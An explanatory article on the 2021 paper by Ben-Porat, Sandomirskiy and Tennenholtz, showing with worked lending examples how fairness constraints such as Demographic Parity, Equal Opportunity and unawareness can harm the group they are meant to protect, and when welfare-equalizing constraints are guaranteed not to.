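# Fairness constraints that harm protected groups: the 2021 paper by Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz

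## The lending model and the fairness constraints

Banks, employers and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or release before trial. A model built only for profit or accuracy can give one ethnic group or sex far worse results than another. Computer scientists have therefore proposed fairness constraints, which are mathematical conditions that the decisions must meet, such as equal approval rates for men and women. A regulator picks the condition, and the firm then chooses the decisions that serve it best among those that meet the condition.

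Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, showed that such a condition can leave a disadvantaged group worse off than no condition at all. A fairness constraint relies on a guess about what a loan is worth to the people who get one. If the guess is wrong, the bank's cheapest way to comply may be to cut lending to the group that was already doing badly. This cannot happen when the guess correctly identifies which group was doing badly before the constraint. Earlier work had found harm that builds up over time, as defaults lower a group's credit scores, but the harm here is immediate.

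The three authors work where computer science and economics overlap. Omer Ben-Porat was a doctoral student at the Technion under Moshe Tennenholtz, who has been on its faculty since 1993. Fedor Sandomirskiy, a microeconomic theorist, was a postdoc there and has since moved to Princeton's economics department. They posted the preprint in May 2019 and published the final version in May 2021 in the proceedings of AAAI, an AI conference.

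In the preprint, Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz argued for a family of constraints they call welfare-equalizing, and in the conclusion they promised a constraint under which the disadvantaged group is "always better off". They mentioned that the regulator might be wrong about borrowers' utility only as a possible criticism, which they answered with a corollary. They made that criticism the subject of the published version, *Protecting the Protected Group* (2021). They call the gap between what the regulator assumes and what borrowers actually value the *mismatch*, and they regard it as unavoidable because the value of a loan to a particular person is a private matter.

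### Borrowers, a bank and a regulator

Each borrower in the model has observable features X (salary, job history, education, assets, perhaps the size of the loan) and a sensitive attribute A, such as sex, which takes the value 0 or 1. The people who share a value of A form a protected group, so the term also covers a group that is not disadvantaged. Each borrower also has a quality Y that nobody knows at the time of the decision. Y is 1 for good borrowers, who would repay, and 0 for bad borrowers, who would default.

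The bank cares about revenue and nothing else. It gains α₊ from a loan that a borrower repays and loses α₋ on a default. It cannot see Y, but it knows from historical data exactly how likely each type of applicant is to repay:

p(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a)

Real lenders only estimate this number, often badly. The idealization does useful work in the argument, though: whatever goes wrong in the model, nobody can blame it on skewed data or a bigoted loan officer. The bank's decision rule, or classifier, is a function c(x, a) between 0 and 1 that gives each type of applicant a probability of getting a loan. The bank picks c to maximize

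R(c) = E[ c(X, A) · (α₊Y − α₋(1 − Y)) ]

The regulator cares about how well each group does, but it cannot order the bank to make particular loans. It can only rule out some classifiers, and the bank then takes the most profitable one that remains.

### What the bank does when left alone

A loan to an applicant who repays with probability p brings the bank α₊p − α₋(1 − p) on average. Collecting the terms in p turns this into

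(α₊ + α₋) · (p − t), where t = α₋ / (α₊ + α₋)

A loan is profitable exactly when p is greater than t, so the bank lends to everyone above that threshold and nobody else. At p = t the bank is indifferent, and in the model it refuses the loan to avoid paperwork. If a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns, t is 2/3.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues derived the rule in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) for judges deciding which defendants to detain before trial. They pointed out that a single threshold already satisfies one reasonable idea of equality, since it holds everybody to the same standard. Ben-Porat and colleagues let the gain and the loss vary with X, because loans of different sizes bring in different sums, so their threshold can also vary with X, but never with A.

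The same standard can still produce very different results for groups that are equally creditworthy on average. Suppose t is 2/3 and each group divides evenly into two types of applicant. In the first group, the types repay with probability 0.4 and 0.6. In the second, they repay with probability 0 and 1. The average repayment probability is 0.5 in both groups, but everyone in the first group falls below the threshold and gets no loan, while half of the second group gets loans.

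The bank can tell less from the features of the 0.4/0.6 group (the "opaque" group) than from those of the 0/1 group (the "transparent" group). The opaque group has just as many good borrowers, but the bank cannot identify them and, at these prices, won't risk lending to anyone in the group.

### Three constraints

Demographic Parity (DP) requires the bank to give loans to both groups at the same rate:

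E[c(X, A) | A = 0] = E[c(X, A) | A = 1]

Equal Opportunity (EO) requires the same rate among good borrowers only:

E[c(X, 0) | A = 0, Y = 1] = E[c(X, 1) | A = 1, Y = 1]

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced EO in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they thought DP had two flaws. A bank can satisfy DP by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it lends to the same percentage of each. And if the groups repay at different rates, DP forbids a perfect classifier (one that lends to every good borrower and no bad one), which EO always permits.

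Unawareness forbids the bank to use the sensitive attribute at all:

c(x, 0) = c(x, 1) for every x

The bank then uses the repayment rate of everyone who shares the features x, regardless of group, and lends when that pooled rate is above t. This is a weak safeguard because, as Hardt and colleagues note, other features often reveal the attribute.

A profit-seeking bank responds differently to each constraint, as an example with the opaque and transparent groups shows. In this example, each group has 100 applicants, and the bank gains 1 per repaid loan and loses 2 per default. It therefore earns 1 on a loan to a sure payer, but loses an average of 0.2 on a loan at p = 0.6 and 0.8 on a loan at p = 0.4.

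| Rule | Loans in opaque group | Loans in transparent group | Bank's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| DP | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| EO | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Unawareness | 50 | 50 | 40 or 10 |

Under DP, the bank wants to keep lending to its 50 borrowers who are sure to repay, so it also makes 50 loans to the better type in the opaque group and accepts a loss of 10. In effect, it holds the two groups to different thresholds, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally under this constraint.

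EO is harder to satisfy. Lending to all the 0.6 applicants reaches 30 of the opaque group's 50 good borrowers, or 60 percent. To reach the rest, the bank would have to lend to the 0.4 applicants too, for a further loss of 40. It loses less by lending to only 60 percent of the good borrowers in the transparent group, which means turning away 20 people who are certain to repay.

Hardt and colleagues would see merit in that expense, because their constraint moves the cost of poor prediction from the borrowers to the bank and so gives the bank a reason to predict better. Here, a new feature that distinguished good borrowers from bad ones in the opaque group would let the bank satisfy EO at no cost and raise its profit to 100. Until the bank finds one, the 20 sure payers also bear part of the cost.

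The result under Unawareness depends on which applicants in the opaque group happen to share their features with the sure payers. If the 0.6 applicants do, the pooled repayment rate is 0.8 and the bank lends to both. If the 0.4 applicants do instead, the pooled rate is 0.7, still above 2/3, so the bank lends to the half of the opaque group that is less likely to repay and refuses the other half.

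### Putting a value on a loan

Counting loans is a crude way to measure how well a group is doing. One borrower may have a rich uncle and another no alternative, and a loan that ends in default may do its recipient more harm than good. Ben-Porat and colleagues therefore give each borrower an underlying utility v(x, a, y), which is what the loan is really worth to that person. A refusal is worth zero. The welfare of group a under a classifier c is the average over all its members, including those whom the bank refuses:

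W_v(a, c) = E[ v(X, A, Y) · c(X, A) | A = a ]

They also assume that for any given x and a, the average value of a loan is not negative, on the grounds that no rational person would apply for a loan expecting to lose by it. This assumption is more restrictive than it looks. If a loan is worth 1 to someone who repays and −1 to someone who defaults, the assumption fails for every applicant with p below one half, and such people do apply for loans. The authors say they can relax the assumption.

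The regulator does not know v. It has to put something in its place, an assumed utility u, and it can then require the bank to equalize the two groups' welfare as measured by u. This is the welfare-equalizing constraint, or u-WE:

W_u(0, c) = W_u(1, c)

The constraint requires the two groups to have equal welfare but lets the bank choose the level. A bank that lends to nobody satisfies it for any u, because both groups then have zero welfare. Other economically minded proposals in the field would maximize the welfare of the worse-off group. Ben-Porat and colleagues chose equality because it keeps the regulator's demand separate from the bank's selfish objective, making it possible to see how the demand changes the bank's decisions.

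DP and EO are both special cases of equal welfare. If u = 1 for everybody, a group's welfare is the share of its members who get loans, so equal welfare is the same as DP. A regulator who imposes DP acts as if a loan were worth the same to everyone, including those who will default on it.

For EO, the loan must be worth something to good borrowers only, which suggests u = y. That is not quite right. With u = y, a group's welfare is the share of *all* its members who are good borrowers with loans:

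W_y(a, c) = P(Y = 1 | A = a) · E[c(X, A) | Y = 1, A = a]

EO equalizes only the second factor. Suppose 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other would repay, and the bank lends to half of the good borrowers in each. EO holds, but the two welfares are 0.4 and 0.2. To equalize them, the bank would have to lend to good borrowers in the low-repayment group at twice the rate it uses for those in the other group. Worse, requiring equal welfare would rule out the perfect classifier, which gives welfares of 0.8 and 0.4. DP has the same defect, which EO was supposed to fix.

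The remedy is to divide by the first factor:

u(x, a, y) = y · β_a, where β_a = 1 / P(Y = 1 | A = a)

With β_a included, each group's welfare runs from 0 to 1, reaching 1 when all its good borrowers have loans, and u-WE is exactly EO. The preprint left β_a out, which matters unless the groups repay at the same rate. Economists call this kind of rescaling "relative welfare" and use it to make groups comparable. As a statement about what people value, however, it is strange. In the 80/40 example, β_a is 1.25 for one group and 2.5 for the other, so a regulator who imposes EO assumes that a loan is worth twice as much to a good borrower in the group with a smaller share of good borrowers.

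The same method also works when borrowers need different sums m(x). The regulator can weight each good borrower by the sum they need, which Ben-Porat and colleagues call Heterogeneous-EO. Their printed scaling factor, one over the group's average m, seems to be a mistake, because when everyone needs the same sum it gives the unscaled u = y instead of EO. Dividing by the average of y · m(x) would fix this.

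### "Disadvantaged" and "harm"

Both words have exact meanings in the paper, and both refer to the bank's unconstrained classifier, written here as c_unc. Group a is disadvantaged if it has the lower welfare when the bank is free to do as it likes:

W_v(a, c_unc) < W_v(1 − a, c_unc)

With u in place of v, the same inequality defines the u-disadvantaged group, the one that looks disadvantaged to the regulator. This may not be the group that is disadvantaged under v. A group may get fewer loans yet benefit more from them, for instance because its members cannot borrow elsewhere.

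A constraint harms group a if the group's welfare falls once the bank has adjusted. With c* for the most profitable classifier that the constraint allows, this means

W_v(a, c*) < W_v(a, c_unc)

A constraint harms a group if it leaves the group worse off, on average, than it was before the constraint. A constraint can therefore close the gap between the groups completely and still harm both, by making both worse off. A group's average can also rise while some of its members lose their loans, and this does not count as harm to the group.

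Suppose that every loan in the small example really is worth 1. EO then harms the transparent group, which was better off to begin with, by lowering its welfare from 0.5 to 0.3. The opaque group is the disadvantaged one, and it gains under all three constraints. It starts with no loans and a welfare of zero, and its welfare cannot fall below zero because loans are assumed not to be harmful on average. A constraint can therefore harm a disadvantaged group only if that group would receive some loans without the constraint.

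## Worked examples in which a fairness constraint does harm

### Equal Opportunity and the group with fewer loans

In the main example that Ben-Porat and colleagues give of a harmful constraint, both groups get some loans to begin with. The groups are equal in size, and each divides evenly into three types of applicant, who repay with these probabilities:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
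| Group 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Group 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bank gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it lends to applicants whose chance of repaying is above 2/3. This example uses 700 applicants of each type, or 2,100 in each group, so that the paper's fractions of a population become whole numbers of people.

Without a fairness constraint, the bank lends to 1,400 people in group 0 and earns an average of 1/4 on each, or 350 in total. In group 1 it lends to the 700 sure payers and earns 700. Every borrower in the example values a loan equally (v = 1), so a group's welfare is its loan rate. This rate is 2/3 for group 0 and 1/3 for group 1, so group 1 is disadvantaged.

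The regulator does not know this and imposes EO, which compares the groups' lending rates among good borrowers only. Group 0 has 1,225 good borrowers (525 in each of the first two types and 175 in the third), and the bank lends to 1,050 of them, or 6/7. The bank lends to all 700 good borrowers in group 1, so group 0 is worse off by the regulator's measure.

The bank can close this gap of 1/7 by raising group 0's rate or lowering group 1's. Raising group 0's rate would mean lending to the 175 good borrowers of the third type. The bank cannot tell them apart from the 525 bad ones, so it would have to lend to all 700, at an average loss of 1.25 each and a total loss of 875. Lowering group 1's rate only requires refusing 100 people who are certain to repay, which costs the bank 100. A mixture of the two would cost more than refusals alone, so the bank refuses the 100 people.

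Group 1's loan rate falls from 1/3 to 2/7. Group 0 gets the same loans as before, and the bank's profit drops from 1,050 to 950, so no one gains. The gap the regulator measures falls from 14 percentage points to zero, but the gap in welfare widens from 33 points to 38.

The result holds for a wide range of default costs. The preprint gives it for any lending threshold between 5/8 and 3/4, but that range is too narrow because it is based on the cost of one loan in each group, whereas EO is measured in shares of good borrowers. With the correct comparison, the bank cuts group 1's loans at any threshold between 11/32 and 3/4. A default can therefore cost from about half to three times what a repaid loan earns.

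Group 1 is disadvantaged even if only good borrowers benefit from loans. All its good borrowers get loans, but setting v = 1 treats the other two thirds of its applicants, who are certain to default, as missing out. If a loan is instead worth 1 to a good borrower and nothing to a bad one, group 0's welfare is 1,050 out of 2,100, or 1/2, and group 1's is still 1/3. EO still lowers group 1's welfare to 2/7. Even if defaulting hurts the borrower, group 1 stays behind as long as a default does less harm than a repaid loan does good.

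The scaling factor β_a in EO's assumed utility therefore misleads the regulator. It makes a good borrower's loan count for 3 in group 1 and only about 1.7 in group 0, which reverses the order of the groups. The preprint, which omitted this factor, concluded that EO never hurts the disadvantaged group if only good borrowers benefit. That conclusion is false for these numbers unless one measures welfare per good borrower instead of per person.

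### The same applicants under Demographic Parity

The preprint also uses this table of applicants to show the reverse case. Suppose that only good borrowers benefit from loans, and that a group's true welfare is the share of its good borrowers who get one. Group 0 is now the disadvantaged group, with a welfare of 6/7 against the other group's 1. But the regulator assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone and imposes DP.

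In this version the bank gains 2 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default. Its threshold is 3/5, and without a constraint it makes the same loans as before. Under DP the regulator compares loan rates, which are 2/3 in group 0 and 1/3 in group 1, so group 1 counts as worse off. Everyone in group 1 without a loan is certain to default, so lending to 700 of them would cost the bank 2,100. Withdrawing 700 loans from group 0 would cost only 525, because those loans earn an average of 0.75 each. The bank therefore withdraws them, which leaves group 1 as it was and lowers the share of group 0's good borrowers who get a loan from 6/7 to 3/7.

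This harm is much larger than in the EO example, since group 0 loses half its loans here and group 1 lost only a seventh of its loans there. But it also depends more on how one measures welfare. If one averages over all members of each group, group 0 starts ahead, at 1/2 against 1/3, so DP harms the advantaged group, though it pushes that group down to 1/4, below group 1.

The bank would make the same choice under DP at the first example's prices, so the two constraints can share a table:

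| Constraint | Loans in group 0 | Loans in group 1 | Good borrowers served, group 0 | Good borrowers served, group 1 | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | 700 | 6/7 | All | 1,050 |
| EO | 1,400 | 600 | 6/7 | 6/7 | 950 |
| DP | 700 | 700 | 3/7 | All | 875 |

Neither constraint produces any new loans. If the regulator in the first example had known that everyone values a loan equally, it would have chosen DP. Group 1 would then have kept its 700 loans but gained nothing, and group 0 would have lost half its loans.

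### Unawareness and lost information

A regulator can also do harm without making any guess about what loans are worth. Ben-Porat and colleagues show this with a smaller table, in which all four types of applicant are equally common:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Group 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The same feature is a good sign in one group and a bad sign in the other. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz mention a real case in which having children is associated with more time at work for men and less for women.

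The bank again gains 2 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so its threshold is 3/5. There are 300 applicants of each type. The bank lends to the better half of each group, 600 people in all, and earns 200. This already satisfies DP, because half of each group gets loans, and EO, because two thirds of each group's good borrowers get them. However, the bank can only lend this way if it interprets the feature differently for the two groups.

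Under unawareness, the bank can't do that. The pooled repayment rate is now 1/2 for every value of x, and a loan at that rate loses the bank 0.5 on average, so the bank stops lending. Both groups go from 300 loans to none, and the bank's profit falls from 200 to zero. All three parties are worse off, whatever value borrowers place on a loan.

Under Unawareness, the bank would like to lend to the better half of each group but can no longer tell which half that is. In the EO example, by contrast, it knows who the sure payers are and turns some of them away. Unawareness does not rely on any assumption about borrowers' utility, so mismatch cannot be the cause of the harm here. A better estimate of that utility would not help, but letting the bank use the sensitive attribute again would.

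Losing information can also increase lending. If the threshold were between 1/3 and 1/2, the pooled rate would be high enough for the bank to lend to everyone. Borrowers would get twice as many loans, and only the bank would be worse off.

### Closing a gap by taking away

Both EO and DP let the bank choose how much to lend. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) trace a wider problem to that freedom. A firm will make one group worse off if that is cheaper than making the other better off, which philosophers call *levelling down*.

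Mittelstadt and colleagues also explain that reversing a model's least certain decisions reduces its accuracy least, so a firm that wants to close a gap with little loss is likely to start with borderline cases. In the DP example, the bank does this by dropping applicants with a 3/4 chance of repaying, who were not far above the threshold.

In the EO example, the bank instead refuses the applicants it is surest will repay, because they are the only people in group 1 who would otherwise get loans. Group 1 has few good borrowers, so each refusal lowers the share of them who get loans by a relatively large amount, 1/700. To raise group 0's share by the same amount, the bank would need to lend to 1.75 more good borrowers, which means making seven loans to applicants with a 1/4 chance of repaying. The refusal costs the bank 1, while the seven loans cost it 8.75. Under EO, having few good borrowers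 can itself make a group one where the bank loses less by cutting loans.

Both examples are unusually stark because they have so few types of applicant. Real repayment rates are more spread out, so group 0 would include people just below the threshold to whom the bank could lend at almost no loss. The bank would make some of those loans before it began refusing applicants in group 1 who were certain to repay. Mittelstadt and colleagues expect this mixed response in ordinary cases, with the group that does worse on the chosen measure gaining something. The regulator in the EO example could then cite some real gains, but they would go to group 0, which was already better off.

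A fairness constraint can do similar harm even when the decision maker, unlike the bank, wants accuracy rather than profit. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a hospital system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its designers can first reclassify some borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when the false alarms become too many, the designers can still close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. More white patients then go undiagnosed, and no Black patient benefits.

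The harm is also easy to miss. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *How to Avoid Harmful Algorithmic Fairness?* (2021), a plain-language explainer of the argument, warns that the regulator "will proudly state it supports the disadvantaged group while actually harming it". In the EO example, the regulator could have spotted a problem in its own figures, because the shares of good borrowers served went from 6/7 and 1 to 6/7 and 6/7, and neither group gained. But fairness reports, as Mittelstadt and colleagues note, tend to give only the difference between the groups. Here that difference fell to zero, which looks like a complete success. Even the full figures would not have shown that group 1 was the one that needed help.

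### How well Goodhart's law fits

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, argue more broadly that enforcing a fairness metric can defeat its purpose. They accept that a metric can be a good measure of fairness under particular moral and factual assumptions. DP may be reasonable, for example, if everyone benefits from a favourable decision and the groups differ only because of past injustice. But an algorithm that maximizes accuracy subject to DP ignores those assumptions. It equalizes the percentage of each group that receives a favourable decision, which may or may not benefit the people who receive one.

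One of the paper's examples is a disease that is equally common in two groups but often has no symptoms in one of them, so doctors miss more cases there. Demographic parity would require the doctors to treat more people in that group. Many of the extra patients would get severe side effects and no benefit, because nothing indicates which of the apparently healthy people are ill. The two groups would still not benefit equally, even though they were treated at the same rate.

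They also argue that changing a group's threshold cannot improve predictions about that group. If the model predicts well for one group and badly for another, the algorithm may have to equalize error rates by making the good predictions worse, sometimes by lottery. In the EO example, the bank does this when it refuses one in seven of the identical group 1 applicants who are sure to repay. Weerts and colleagues object that a lottery gives identical people different answers. There is no doubt about these applicants, so the lottery can't be defended on the ground that it affects only doubtful cases.

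Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz acknowledge that taking opportunities away from one group can sometimes help the other. If an employer has a fixed number of interviews to offer, turning down a candidate from one group makes room for a candidate from the other. The bank in the lending model has no such limit, so refusing one person a loan doesn't make a loan available to anyone else.

Weerts and colleagues say that enforcing a metric "often" fails to produce the fair distribution that motivated it. Their evidence is a set of simplified cases, which they acknowledge cover only the direct, short-term effects of a model in isolation. The cases show that such failures are possible and how they happen, but not that they happen often.

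Weerts and colleagues present the problem as an instance of Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form: a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Weerts and colleagues argue that anyone who builds a fairness constraint into an algorithm has to assume that fairness measures are an exception to this law.

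The law fits the case in which everyone values a loan equally and the regulator correctly chooses DP. Before the constraint, the difference in loan rates is a good measure of how far group 1 is behind. Afterwards the difference is zero, but group 1 still has the same 700 loans. The measure is no longer informative because the bank had a reason to change it.

It fits the EO example less well, because there the measure ranked the groups in the wrong order even before it became a target. A regulator who only published the figures would have misled people about which group was worse off. Making the measure a target turned that mistake into lost loans, but it did not spoil a previously good measure.

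*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes what can happen when someone selects very hard for a high score on an imperfect measure. The selection can remain useful, become useless or do harm, depending on whether extreme values are more common in the real goal or in the measure's errors. The EO example also ends in harm, but without extreme pressure. Even a lenient rule that tolerated a gap of 10 percentage points would leave group 1 with 30 fewer loans, and the rule does not help the group at any level of strictness.

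Weerts and colleagues read the law more loosely, as a reminder that it is hard to foresee all the effects of an intervention in a complex world. All the examples fit that reading, including Unawareness, which sets no target and only restricts what the bank may look at. But a regulator can't use a law this loose to tell which constraints will do harm, or to which group.

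## When a welfare-equalizing constraint helps the disadvantaged group

Ben-Porat and colleagues give a more usable test in Theorem 4. If the same group is disadvantaged under both the assumed utility u and the underlying utility v before any constraint, then the welfare-equalizing constraint u-WE never lowers that group's underlying welfare. The regulator can therefore be badly wrong about what a loan is worth without harming that group, as long as it correctly identifies which group is worse off.

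The proof shows that the bank never lowers welfare below the worse-off group's starting level. This is not obvious even when the regulator knows v exactly, since the bank could comply by refusing everybody.

### Why the group that looks worse off keeps its loans

A new example illustrates the proof. Each group has 100 applicants. The bank gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 1 on a default, so its threshold for lending is a repayment probability of 1/2. In group 0, 40 people are certain to repay and 60 each repay with probability 0.4. In group 1, 60 are certain to repay and 40 are certain to default. Without a constraint, the bank makes 40 loans in group 0 and 60 in group 1. The regulator then imposes DP, and for now every applicant actually values a loan at 1.

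Let R_a*(w) be the most the bank can earn from group a while giving that group an assumed welfare of w. This function is concave (a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph) because the bank can mix any two decision rules by tossing a coin for each applicant. The mixture gives the average of the two welfares and the average of the two revenues, and the best rule for that average welfare earns at least as much.

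Each curve peaks at the welfare the group gets when the bank is unconstrained. In the example, group 0's curve rises by 1 per loan up to 40 loans, then falls by 0.2 per loan. Group 1's curve rises by 1 per loan up to 60 loans, then falls by 1 per loan.

Under the constraint, the bank has to pick one welfare level for both groups. Below both profit peaks, it would earn more from each group by raising the level, and above both it would earn more by lowering it, so the most profitable common level lies between the peaks. Between 40 and 60 loans, each step up earns the bank 1 in group 1 and costs it 0.2 in group 0, so it chooses 60.

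Proposition 2 describes which applicants get those loans. Write r(x, a) for the bank's average profit on a loan to a given type of applicant and ū(x, a) for that type's average assumed utility. The bank lends when

r(x, a) > λ_a · ū(x, a)

and refuses when the inequality goes the other way. If the two sides are equal, it may lend to only some of the applicants. The number λ_a is the slope of the group's revenue curve at the common welfare level (at a kink, it lies between the slopes on either side). It works like a tax or a subsidy on the group's welfare. Here λ is −0.2 for group 0 and 0.2 for group 1, so the bank behaves as if someone paid it 0.2 for every loan in group 0 and charged it 0.2 for every loan in group 1. That subsidy exactly covers the loss on a 0.4 applicant, and the bank lends to 20 of the 60. Under DP the adjustment is the same for everyone in a group, whereas under EO it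 grows with the applicant's chance of repaying.

The common level is at or above the peak of the u-disadvantaged group, so that group's λ is zero or negative. Anyone in the group who already had a loan was profitable, with r above zero, and still passes the test, so the group keeps all its old loans and may get new ones. Since, by assumption, no type of applicant is made worse off on average by a loan, the group's underlying welfare cannot fall.

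So no type of applicant in the group loses out, which is a stronger guarantee than one about the group's average. But the group may still gain nothing, as happened to group 1 under DP in the earlier example.

### What happens when the order is wrong

The proof uses the underlying utility v only in the last step. Everything before that, including which group the bank taxes and which it subsidizes, depends on u. The group with higher utility under u has a λ of zero or more, so the bank lends only to people in it who were already profitable. That group gets no new loans and may lose some.

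If u and v order the groups differently, the truly disadvantaged group is the one ranked higher under u, and the constraint cannot help it. Ben-Porat and colleagues give this converse only one sentence, but it strengthens their warning considerably, because a regulator with the wrong order risks doing harm and can at best have no effect. If there is no gap under u, the bank already complies and nothing changes.

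Sometimes the order is easy to get right. A group that receives no loans, like the opaque group in the first example, comes last for any utility that is never negative. In other cases the regulator has to keep checking, because a change in interest rates or applicants can reverse the order and make a constraint that used to help start to harm. The order depends on what the bank would do without the constraint, and nobody sees those decisions once the constraint is in force.

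Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz call the extension to more than two groups straightforward. The protection does extend to the lowest group, but not to a group in the middle. Suppose a bank lends to three groups of equal size, in which 20, 40 and 60 percent of applicants are certain to repay and the rest are certain to default, and a default costs the bank three times what a repaid loan earns. Under DP, raising the common approval rate above 20 percent would cost the bank 3 in the lowest group for every 2 it earned in the other two, so the rate stays at 20 percent. The middle group loses half its loans, even though it was well behind the top group.

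### How wrong the regulator can be about utilities

Corollary 6 gives a condition under which a regulator whose estimates are roughly right can trust its ordering of the groups by welfare. Suppose that for every kind of borrower, the true value of a loan is between 1/α and α times the assumed value. The ordering is then certain to be right if the ratio of the groups' assumed welfares is below 1/α² or above α².

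With α = 1.2, those limits are about 0.69 and 1.44. If the assumed welfares are 0.30 and 0.50, their ratio is 0.6, which is below the lower limit. In the worst case, the regulator has underestimated the first by a factor of 1.2 and overestimated the second by the same factor. The true values are then 0.36 and about 0.42, still in the same order. If the assumed welfares are 0.40 and 0.50, the same errors give true values of 0.48 and about 0.42, so the regulator may have picked the wrong group.

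The corollary does not apply to the regulator who imposed EO in the main example of harm. Imposing EO amounts to assuming that a loan is worth nothing to a bad borrower, but in that example it was worth 1, so no finite α bounds the error. The estimates are too far off even among good borrowers, for whom EO implies loan values of about 1.7 in group 0 and 3 in group 1. The regulator may rescale its estimates to fit as well as possible, since multiplying u by a constant leaves the constraint unchanged, but α is then still about 1.32. The welfare ratio would have to be below 0.57 or above 1.75, and it was 0.86.

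DP has the reverse problem whenever a loan is worth nothing to a borrower who defaults. The corollary is therefore mainly useful to a regulator who has estimated what loans are worth to different borrowers. A regulator who simply adopts DP or EO has to establish the order another way.

### Computing the constrained rule

With a few thousand types of applicant, the bank can find its best rule by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a sum subject to linear conditions. The bank chooses each type's probability of getting a loan to maximize expected profit, subject to equal assumed welfare and to every probability lying between 0 and 1.

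For richer data that program becomes too large, so Ben-Porat and colleagues use the threshold rule instead. The bank guesses a welfare level, searches in each group for the λ that produces it, and adds up the revenue. Because total revenue is concave in the welfare level, any local maximum is also the global maximum, and the bank can keep narrowing the range that contains the best level. The number of steps grows only with the square of the logarithm of the precision required.

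Proposition 8 deals with a bank that has only estimates of profits and utilities. If all of these are scaled to be at most 1 in size, and the average error in each is at most η, the bank can come within ε of both the best revenue and equal true welfare, where

ε = 2 · √( 6η · (1/P(A = 0) + 1/P(A = 1)) )

This guarantee is very weak. With equal groups and an average error of 0.01, ε is 0.98, while two welfares between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1. Reducing ε to 0.1 requires an average error of about 0.0001. A bank might do much better in practice, since this is a worst-case bound. But the proposition also assumes the bank has a sample of borrowers whose true utilities it knows, while the paper's argument starts from the premise that those utilities are private.

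Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah (2020) independently arrived at the same constraint in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers via Economic Fairness Notions* and called it group equability. According to Ben-Porat and colleagues, that work also shows that earlier fairness constraints are special cases. It focuses mainly on how to learn a good classifier from a limited sample, and therefore on whether a rule that is fair on the training data stays fair on new applicants. Ben-Porat and colleagues mostly assume that this problem does not arise. Unlike Hossain and colleagues, they also consider what happens when the regulator is wrong about the utilities.

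### Loans that leave the borrower worse off

The last step of the proof works only if every new loan is worth at least zero on average. Suppose instead that in the example with 40 and 60 sure payers, a repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower and a default is worth −1. Before the constraint, only sure payers have loans, so the groups' welfares are 0.40 and 0.60, as are their loan rates, and group 0 is disadvantaged under both u and v. Under DP, group 0 again gets 20 more loans, all to people with a 0.4 chance of repaying. On average 8 of them repay and 12 default, so the group's total welfare falls by 4.

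| | Loans in group 0 | Group 0's welfare if every loan is worth 1 | Group 0's welfare if a default is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| DP | 60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Group 1 stays at 0.60 throughout, so the gap in welfare widens from 0.20 to 0.24 while the gap in loan rates closes completely.

Ben-Porat and colleagues remark in their conclusion that allowing negative average utilities does not alter their statements. This example shows that the remark is wrong for Theorem 4, which is meant for regulators who assume incorrect utilities. The remark does hold for group welfare if the regulator assumes the true utilities, because the common welfare level still lies between the two starting levels. Such a regulator would leave group 0 at 0.40 and lower group 1 to the same level.

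Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz defend their assumption by arguing that rational people would not apply for harmful loans. This argument requires applicants to know their own chances of repaying about as well as the bank does, but the bank has years of data on people like them.

How harmful a default must be for DP to lower group 0's welfare depends on what the bank gains from a repaid loan and loses on a default, because all the new loans go to people the bank would rather refuse. If the ratio of the harm from a default to the benefit from a repaid loan is the same for the borrower as for the bank, both break even at the same repayment probability, and no new loan makes its recipient better off on average. In the example both ratios are 1, but DP would lower group 0's welfare at any borrower ratio above 2/3.

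Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) had described this kind of harm in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. They showed that a fairness constraint can push a bank to lend to members of the disadvantaged group who are likely to default, and that those defaults then lower the group's average credit score. If v includes the harm from a damaged credit score, the model represents this delayed harm immediately as negative utility. Theorem 4 guarantees that a group won't lose loans it already had, but the constraint can still lead to new loans that harm the group.

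### The legal problem with a separate rule for each group

Under Proposition 2, the bank holds two applicants with the same chance of repaying to different standards because they belong to different groups. A lender in the United States generally cannot do this by race or sex, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, as amended, prohibits credit discrimination on those and several other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B, which it amended in April 2026. Under the official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a credit scoring system may use no protected characteristic except age, and it may not count old age against an applicant. A lender also may not use a neutral-looking criterion as a proxy for a protected characteristic in order to favour or disfavour a group.

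Lenders used to be able to get around this with a special purpose credit program, which let them reserve loans for a group that their usual standards shut out. The amended regulation bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible, but it exempts nonprofit programs and those authorized by federal or state law. Seven federal agencies have also withdrawn a 2022 statement on such programs, and the housing finance regulator, FHFA (2026), warns creditors not to rely on it.

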